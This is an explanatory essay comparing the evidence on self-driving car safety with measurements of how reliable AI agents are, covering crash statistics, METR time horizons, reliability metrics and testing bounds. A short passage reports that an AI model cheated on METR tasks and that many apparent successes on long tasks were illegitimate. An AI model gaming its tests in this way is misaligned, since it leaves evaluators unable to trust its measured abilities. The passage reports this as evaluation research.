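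Waymo therefore judged its cars reliable enough to carry the public when it had driven very few miles without a safety driver. It drove only 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020. Until then it had driven mostly with safety drivers, and in January 2020 it reported a total of 20 million miles on public roads.

Driverless cars may also still need help from people. Waymo's cars can request it from remote staff, for example when the software can't determine which lane to take. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, suspects that these staff do more than passengers realise, although he says he has no inside knowledge of Waymo.

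### Waymo's crash record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers and covers the 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It found statistically significant reductions in crashes with an injury, an airbag deployment or a suspected serious injury. The largest total reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less common (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo carried out the analysis, though the journal is independent.

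Waymo has since applied the same methods to its data through June 2026. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes in the counties where Waymo operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them are not reported to the police.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
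|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals are simple calculations from the number of Waymo crashes and do not account for any error in the human benchmark. The last row is based on about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark.

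The reductions differ greatly between kinds of crash. The next table covers most of the injury crashes, whoever was at fault.

| Kind of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
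| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

In their first three years, new human drivers improve most at turning across traffic and yielding. Waymo's cars are strongest in much the same situations. Nearly half of their remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear, and in most of those another driver probably ran into the back of the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues counted 15 two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes serious enough to report to the police, and the Waymo was in front in 13 of them.

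### Independent checks

Until June 2025, when the US government raised the reporting threshold, federal rules required self-driving car companies to report even trivial contacts, such as a scrape that no ordinary driver would mention to the police. To account for this in comparing the cars with human drivers, Teoh and two colleagues read the accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They concluded that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of them.

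That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

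For San Francisco, the human benchmarks differ more than the results for Waymo do. Waymo puts the human injury-crash rate there at 6.71 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for some of the gap. Much of the rest is probably because Waymo's benchmark focuses on the denser parts of the city, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. The cars do well by either benchmark, but the size of their advantage depends heavily on which one is used. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while the IIHS figures imply 76% fewer.

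The advantage in injuries looks larger than it is because many of the driverless cars were empty. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo, so only people outside it could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 28% of driverless cars' crashes, across all companies, involved an injury, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. When someone was inside the driverless car, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. This correction is imperfect because cars carrying passengers may take different routes at different times from cars driving to their next pickup.

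Jang's data also support the view that other drivers cause most of the rear-end crashes. In the more serious ones, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers as a whole, the two numbers must be equal. But a car that brakes abruptly could get hit more often, which would lower this ratio even if the car hit other vehicles just as often.

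Another weakness is that the companies write the crash accounts themselves. Jang used a language model to classify the accounts, then checked the results against the recorded points of contact. Those points showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang attributes the discrepancy to the companies' wording. Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of account to judge which vehicle mainly caused a crash. Slanted wording may mislead human readers less than it misled the model, but nobody has tested that.

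Insurance claims are a separate check on these accounts. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* summarises a study in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers, and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

These sources agree that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver on the city streets where they operate. IIHS's president, David Harkey, calls them safer "on a limited scale" in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026). According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. A person who passes a driving test can drive anywhere, including on snowy roads, which none of these comparisons cover.

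### Rare failures and recalls

Individual crashes, rather than average crash rates, ended the programmes of two of Waymo's competitors. In 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian. In 2023, a car from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes.

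Waymo has had less serious failures. Its first recall, in February 2024, came after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other in Phoenix. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and Waymo's software predicted its path wrongly. All of Waymo's cars ran the same software, so they could repeat an unusual mistake that two human drivers would be unlikely to make minutes apart. A software correction can also reach the whole fleet, whereas each new human driver has to learn about left turns separately.

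Such corrections don't always work the first time. Waymo recalled its software again in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Austin's school district had reported more cases after an earlier fix. The US National Transportation Safety Board has also opened an investigation into a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The car-trade outlet CBT News noted in its report on the IIHS study that Waymo was still expanding despite "a string of recent recalls".

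School buses are common on weekday mornings, but encounters with them make up a tiny share of all driving. A car could mishandle every encounter without much effect on its crash rate, as long as no child stepped into the road.

### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla's cars have driven themselves far more miles than Waymo's, but nearly always with a person in the driver's seat who was responsible for the car. In 2016, Tesla expected regulators around the world to want about 6 billion miles of evidence before approving self-driving. By the end of 2025, its customers had driven more than that with the system it calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but they still had to watch the road.

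In late 2025, Tesla reported about 5 million miles per major collision for cars using this system, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. The first figure measures the person and the software together, because drivers can brake before a software mistake causes a collision. As with learner drivers, a clean supervised record is weak evidence of how the software would perform alone. Teslas are also newer than the average car, and their owners may use the system mostly on easier roads.

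Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. In June 2025, it began a small robotaxi service in Austin with an employee in the front passenger seat, and in January 2026 it started carrying some passengers without one. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because the other companies published little or no mileage, and billions of supervised miles can't substitute for driverless ones.

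### The march of nines

In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, published in October 2025, Karpathy argued that self-driving took so long because "every single nine" of reliability "is the same amount of work". He counted a demonstration that works 90% of the time as the first nine, 99% as the second, 99.9% as the third, and so on. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there.

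If W is the work needed for one nine, the failure rate after w units of further work is

e(w) = e(0)·10^(−w/W)

This is an exponential curve. On a power law with an exponent of 0.5, each nine takes 100 times as much experience as the one before. If work were measured in miles of driving, the two curves would give very different forecasts.

They can still imply the same timeline if experience grows fast enough. Waymo's total driverless mileage grew 4.8-fold in the 17 months to June 2026. At that pace, it would grow 100-fold in about four years. A company learning along a power law with an exponent of 0.5 would then gain one nine of reliability every four years. The work could feel constant to an engineer, even though each nine needed 100 times as many total miles as the one before.

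The dates fit Karpathy's rule only if we assume a suitable starting reliability. He took a faultless ride in a Waymo around 2014, but such a ride would be likely even if the car failed on one trip in ten, which is one nine of reliability. By the IIHS count, Waymo's cars had a police-reportable crash about once every 780,000 miles between 2021 and 2024. That is one in about 156,000 five-mile trips, or slightly better than five nines. If Waymo started at one nine, it gained four more in seven to ten years, or one about every two years, which is close to Karpathy's estimate for Tesla.

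But the count changes with the starting point. Karpathy dates the first demonstrations to 1986, and from there the average is about nine years for each nine of reliability. The calculation also compares different kinds of failure, since a passenger would consider a ride a failure if the car got stuck, while the IIHS figure counts only crashes. And years are a poor measure of work, since Google's project had a dozen engineers in 2009 and grew into a company of thousands.

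Waymo's record shows little sign of further large gains in reliability since it removed the drivers. In the study covering its first 7.1 million driverless miles, injury crashes were 80% less common than for human drivers. After 271.3 million miles, the figure was 82%. If the crash rate had fallen as a power law in miles driven, with an exponent of 0.5, that 38-fold increase in experience would have cut it by a factor of six, to about 97% below the human rate. The studies used somewhat different benchmarks, but that is unlikely to hide so large an improvement.

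Part of the explanation is that other drivers cause crashes Waymo can do little to prevent, such as when a car waiting at a red light is hit from behind. If Waymo eliminated every injury crash except the front-to-rear ones, its rate would fall by only about half. The service has also expanded into new cities and harder streets. Teoh and colleagues interpret its steady advantage over human drivers as a sign that Waymo has kept its level of safety during this expansion. New British drivers similarly used their growing skill to drive faster and pull out into smaller gaps.

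The march of nines may still describe the years before 2020, when most of the improvement presumably happened, but Waymo has not published the crash rates needed to check this.

### Scaling laws for driving

Measurements of driving networks support the power law more than the march of nines. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo trained networks of different sizes on up to 500,000 hours of recorded driving to predict how nearby road users would move and plan a path for the car. The networks' error fell as a power law in the amount of computation, much as it does for language models. To make the best use of more computation, the team had to increase network size 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data.

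They also tested the networks in simulations where the car's actions changed what happened next. A network can predict recorded traffic well and still drive badly, because its small errors take it into positions that no human driver in the recordings got into. The larger networks did better in these simulations too.

Even so, the curve doesn't show how many crashes a given amount of computation will prevent. It measures average performance, which a towed pickup or a stopped school bus barely affects. The finished car also has other software around the network. Dolgov says that getting started is fairly easy with the best technology of the day, but the really hard problems are in the last 0.0001%, where the models alone are not enough.

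Hutter's model of a learner that fails only on unseen cases suggests why the engineers' work might grow more slowly than the amount of driving the networks need. With an exponent of 0.5, each additional nine of reliability takes 100 times as much driving but only 10 times as many types of case, because most of the driving repeats cases already seen. Engineers who could find and fix each missing type directly would avoid most of that repetition. They would still need 10 times as many fixes for each nine, so the work per nine would stay constant only if each fix took less effort or covered more cases.

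### Why there is no single count of data

Waymo uses simulation to try to avoid the repetition. By August 2024 it had driven tens of billions of simulated miles, according to George and Dolgov, roughly a thousand times its real total. It uses some of these miles to test new software before putting it on the road. In others, engineers turn one recorded event into thousands of variations or create situations that no car has encountered. Waymo can use simulated failures to estimate how often the car would fail on the street only if the simulated pedestrians and drivers behave realistically and it knows how often each situation occurs in real traffic.

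Several totals could therefore serve as the amount of data a driverless car needed.

| Experience | Amount | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Real miles, mostly with a safety driver | about 20 million by January 2020 | finding problems and collecting training examples |
| Recorded driving in the scaling study | 500,000 hours | training networks to predict and plan |
| Simulated miles | tens of billions by August 2024 | testing, and practice on rare cases |
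| Driverless miles | 271.3 million by June 2026 | carrying passengers and measuring safety |

The driverless total is the least suitable figure for comparing how fast people and machines learn. Waymo drove nearly all of those miles after its cars were good enough for public service, and its crash record relative to people has hardly changed since. The total is therefore closer to a measure of how much the cars have worked than of how much driving they needed to learn. The 20 million earlier miles are a better estimate of the real-world driving that went into the first service, though they also include testing.

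Including simulated miles would raise the count about a thousandfold, but they are hard to combine with real miles because thousands of variations on one near miss contain more new information than a single near miss and less than thousands of separate ones. Dolgov rejects a simple count even for real driving, because the network has to learn about the rare cases that matter from the data. An hour on an empty road adds many miles, but the network learns almost nothing about those cases from it.

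Waymo's engineers also supplied knowledge that a different learner would have had to get from data, by mapping the streets and building safeguards around the networks. They rebuilt the learning system several times. In 2009 it relied on hand-designed features and simple classifiers. They added networks for recognising objects around 2012, and after 2017 they adopted transformers to predict what other road users would do. More recently they have added models trained on general images and text, which give the system prior experience from far outside driving.

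Waymo has therefore used its miles since 2009 to teach a succession of different learners. Some of the data carried over from one to the next, and some helped only to show that a method would not work. A company starting today with current methods might need much less data, but it can't be sure until it has driven far enough to measure its own rare failures.

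## AI agents that succeed once and agents that succeed every time

Google's self-driving project took about ten years to get from its first long routes to a public driverless service. A language model can start on many office tasks seconds after reading the instructions. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. It may finish an office task on its first try, but one success doesn't show how often it will succeed again.

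### Learning a task from its instructions

Suppose a shop wants to sort customer complaints into "billing", "delivery" and "other". Someone can paste five complaints with their correct labels into the prompt (the text the model receives) and add a sixth without a label. The model predicts the next token, as it does with any text. Since a label has followed every complaint so far, the next token is most likely a label, and most likely one that fits the sixth complaint as the earlier labels fit theirs. Researchers call this in-context learning.

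Unlike training, in-context learning doesn't change a network's parameters. The examples in the prompt affect the output through attention, the part of a transformer that lets the calculation at each token use earlier tokens. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described a simple mechanism of this kind, the induction head. One part of the network marks each token with the token before it. A later part finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Large models can also match by meaning, so a complaint about a late parcel can raise the probability of the label that followed a complaint about a lost one. Written instructions can replace the examples, partly because developers train models to follow instructions.

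A language model can become competent at a task within a handful of cases or a single page, counting from the first example. Nearly all the learning happened earlier, in pretraining, which for Chinchilla covered about 1.4 trillion tokens. The examples mostly help the model identify which of many familiar kinds of task it faces. Leaving out pretraining is like counting a teenager's driving lessons but not the 16 years before them.

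A model can also pick up a task quickly but do only the easier cases reliably. With a few dozen worked sums in its prompt, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) added two-digit numbers almost perfectly but got only about 80% of three-digit sums and 9% of five-digit sums right. Current models are far better at arithmetic, but they still fail more often on long tasks than on short ones.

A model also retains what it learns in context only until the conversation ends. A surgeon's 250th operation benefits from the previous 249, but an agent handling its 250th refund request in a new conversation is as likely to get it wrong as it was the first time, unless someone has saved notes from earlier requests or the developer has retrained the model. Its learning curve over repeated tasks is therefore flat, and the failure rate at which it stays matters a great deal.

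### One success and eight in a row

Let p be the chance that an agent succeeds on one attempt, and suppose that attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that all k attempts succeed is

pass^k = p^k

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt at a task, it has a 99.999999% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) and a 43% chance of succeeding all eight times (pass^8). To have a 99% chance of succeeding all eight times, it would need a success rate of about 99.87% per attempt.

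Pass@k is the relevant measure for a programmer who can test eight drafts and keep one that works, or for anyone worried about an attacker who needs only one success. An airline whose agent gets the same request from eight customers needs it handled correctly for all eight, so the relevant measure is pass^k.

Real attempts are rarely independent, because tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent fails at a task, the task is probably hard, so the agent is more likely than usual to fail at it again. The table shows three agents that each succeed on 90% of attempts overall.

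| How the 90% arises | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | almost 100% | 43% |
| 80% of tasks always succeed and 20% succeed half the time | 99.9% | 80% |
| 90% of tasks always succeed and 10% never do | 90% | 90% |

Putting the average success rate into the two formulas therefore overestimates pass@k and underestimates pass^k. The agent in the last row is the easiest to use, since people can find out which tasks it fails at and do those themselves.

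The difference is large in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page from a research nonprofit that tests agents on software tasks, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its average success rate was 50% and each task had six runs, METR's usual number, the formulas would give a pass@6 of 98% and a pass^6 of under 2%. The actual figures were about 67% and 33%.

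Several attempts can also fail for the same reason. All copies of a model may misread the same ambiguous instruction, much as two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup within minutes of each other. If an agent deletes a record on its first attempt, a second attempt may be impossible.

### Twelve measures of agent reliability

Accuracy, the share of runs that succeed, can't distinguish the three agents in the table. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve further metrics in four groups, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. Each metric runs from 0 to 1.

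| Dimension | What its metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | how much accuracy remains when tools fail, when data formats or tool interfaces change, and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a Brier score that combines the two |
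| Safety | how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because including it in the average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%.

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers ran every task five times, then tried five rewordings of the instructions, made tools fail with 20% probability and changed the format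 of the data. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence.

They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses among likely tokens, to zero where they could. This should have made repeated runs almost identical, but the runs still varied because tiny rounding differences on the servers can change one token and therefore everything after it.

Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often could not do so on every run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most performed well when tools broke, but rewording a request could make some of them fail. Recent models' stated confidence matched their success rate more closely, but on GAIA it had become no better at distinguishing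 right answers from wrong ones. Recent models also broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The team's online dashboard gives separate figures for each model. On one benchmark, according to Princeton HAL's *Agent*, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 62.8%, a consistency of 0.61 and a robustness of 0.95, for an overall reliability of 0.79. On the other, its accuracy was 79.5%, its consistency 0.84 and its overall reliability 0.89. In the first case, the high robustness score offsets a lot of variation between runs, so a reliability of 0.79 doesn't mean that 79% of tasks succeed.

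The consistency metric can fall even when an agent improves. For outcomes, it is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs on a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. For example, an older agent might always solve half of its tasks and never solve the rest, while a newer one always solves the same half and solves the others 80% of the time. Accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, and the chance of five successes in a row on a random task rises from 50% to 66%, but outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0.68.

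Some of the gap between accuracy and reliability may therefore come from agents starting to solve tasks they used to fail every time. This could also help explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to the larger models having more ways to solve a problem. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, so much of the overall score had little room to rise.

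Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway. They agree that this is true of an agent with perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They also acknowledge that consistency is undesirable in some work, such as brainstorming, and that the choice of metrics and weights is subjective. They used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and relied on a language model to judge safety violations.

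The evidence that highly accurate agents still vary from run to run is stronger than the evidence for the exact trend in the combined score. How much this variation matters depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can still help a programmer who reviews its code, but if it issued refunds on its own, it would mishandle about one in ten.

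### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR measures an AI agent's success against the length of the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person takes. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The agent usually works several times faster than the person.

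METR pays experts to do most of the tasks and times them. It then fits a curve to each agent's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^β)

Here t is the human time, T50 is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the human time at which the same curve passes through 80% success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for recent models, taken from METR's data file in October 2026.

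| Model and release date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

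Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. This looks like the reversal that crossing learning curves can produce, although the uncertainty is too large to be sure. The 95% confidence interval for the 80% horizon is 27 to 170 minutes for Opus 4.6 and 52 to 159 minutes for Gemini.

The ratio between the two horizons does not appear to be shrinking. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that in August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Its ratio of 5.5 is almost the same as Mythos Preview's, but the gap between the horizons grew from under 2 hours for GPT-5 to more than 14 hours for Mythos Preview.

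If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stays steady, the 80% horizon should reach the current 50% horizon after a delay. Metavert gives METR's estimate that horizons double about every 129 days, which makes the delay about ten and a half months. Mythos Preview came eight months after GPT-5, and its 80% horizon was already longer than GPT-5's 50% horizon, so progress between those models was slightly faster. New models with better training produced this gain, so it doesn't show how much practice any one agent would need.

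The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplied every human time by the same factor would not change the ratio between a model's two horizons.

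METR is also running out of long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in its suite, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and only five take 16 hours or more (METR, 2026). Cotra (2026), who works at METR, calls the benchmark nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that measuring these abilities is becoming more difficult.

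Cheating makes the measurement even harder. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 11 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol if it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of the three a robust measurement.

### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of these results in a 2025 essay on the half-life of AI agents' success rates. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by the time a person would need. The agent's success rate therefore falls as tasks get longer, just as pass^k falls as k rises. Similarly, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a chain of 20 steps only 36% of the time.

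In Ord's model, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T50)

The longest task an agent can complete at a success rate of s is therefore T50·log₂(1/s), where T50 is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, shortens the horizon tenfold.

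The model correctly predicts that agents fail more often on long tasks and are highly reliable only on much shorter ones. But it predicts a ratio of 3.1 between the 50% and 80% horizons, and the ratios for GPT-5 and all six AI models in the table are higher. The intervals are wide enough that any one of these ratios could exceed 3.1 by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for all seven, though all were measured on tasks from METR's suites, and a quirk of those tasks could have affected every ratio.

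Averaging over different kinds of task could produce this pattern even if Ord is right about each kind. Suppose an agent's half-life is 1 hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is then 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon 44 minutes, a ratio of 6.8. Early failures on the harder tasks lower the 80% horizon, while longer survival on the easier tasks raises the 50% horizon. Mixing fast and slow learners flattens the average crash curve of new drivers in much the same way.

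The choice of curve matters more as the required success rate rises. This table extends two curves for the early version of Mythos Preview.

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.4 hours | 17.4 hours |
| 80% | 5.6 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 99% | 15 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 90 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 99.9999% | 0.09 seconds | 0.002 seconds |

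The two forecasts for 99% differ more than fourfold. By the last row, the forecasts are meaningless, because nobody can complete a software task in a tenth of a second.

Even the 99% figures may be too optimistic, because success doesn't depend so regularly on task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relationship between human time and difficulty. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. In Ord's model, an agent that succeeds on 80% of 30-minute tasks should succeed on 98.5% of 2-minute ones. Fithian's result implies a much smaller improvement, so splitting a half-hour job into short pieces might not make each piece very reliable.

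A commenter in *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, a LessWrong discussion, points out that some models did better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours. A higher success rate on longer tasks is inconsistent with both curves.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, which is plausible but untested.

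### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents succeeded on work that the company's own researchers gave them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed on 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

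On METR's suite, the best models had reached 50% success on tasks of 12 hours or more by the spring. In October, OpenAI's agents were still slightly below 50% on tasks of two to four hours. The results differ probably partly because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check, while a researcher's task depends on earlier conversations and a familiar body of code. METR also times people who are new to the task, and it found that agents' scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

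The pace of improvement is more similar. If success on OpenAI's tasks falls with task length about as steeply as it does for Mythos Preview on METR's, a rise from 23% to 46% corresponds to a horizon 3.7 times as long. That implies a doubling time of just under four months, close to METR's estimate of 129 days. The comparison is loose because researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

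### Failures too rare for these tests

Most of these tests measure success rates between 50% and 99%, far short of one failure in a million. In Karpathy's terms, they cover the first two nines of reliability, while Waymo's cars have about five. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

The limited number of runs is one obstacle to measuring reliability. Running METR's 228 tasks six times each gives 1,368 attempts. An agent that fails once in 10,000 attempts would have an 87% chance of completing them all, and a perfect score would not distinguish it from an agent that fails once in a million.

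Errors in the tests also make reliability hard to measure. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the answer key. If even one task in 1,000 has a wrong answer in its key, a flawless agent will appear to fail once in 1,000 tasks. Tests can also overstate success. METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

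## How much testing shows that a failure is rare

Proving reliability can take much longer than achieving it. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about the computers that control aircraft and trains in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They argued that even if engineers built a system that almost never failed, nobody would know it until the system had been in use for a very long time.

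### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same chance p of failing on every trial, and that trials are independent. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. At some value of p, that likelihood is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

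p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. The 99% upper bound is about 4.6/n. One failure during the test raises the 95% bound to 4.7/n, and three failures raise it to 7.8/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no complications from keyhole operations. A perfect score on 1,368 attempts at METR's tasks would give an upper bound of 0.22% on the failure rate, or one failure in about 460 attempts. An agent would need 3 million attempts without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a million.

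The 3/n bound means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing a clean record. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n. The bound is also not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be far lower.

### Deaths per mile

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

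That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. The other rows of the table allow for failures.

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
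| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row comes from the formula

n = λ·((z₁ + z₂)/(λ₀ − λ))²

Here λ₀ is the human rate and λ is the car's. The constant z₁ is 1.645, which sets a 5% limit on the risk of approving a car that is no better than people, and z₂ is 0.842, which sets a 20% limit on the risk of missing a real improvement. Because the formula squares the difference between the two rates, small improvements take many more miles to prove than large ones. Proving a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

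Showing a large improvement takes much less driving. For a car with 80% fewer deaths, an exact calculation gives about 580 million miles. The formula is an approximation that becomes inaccurate when a test would include only a few deaths.

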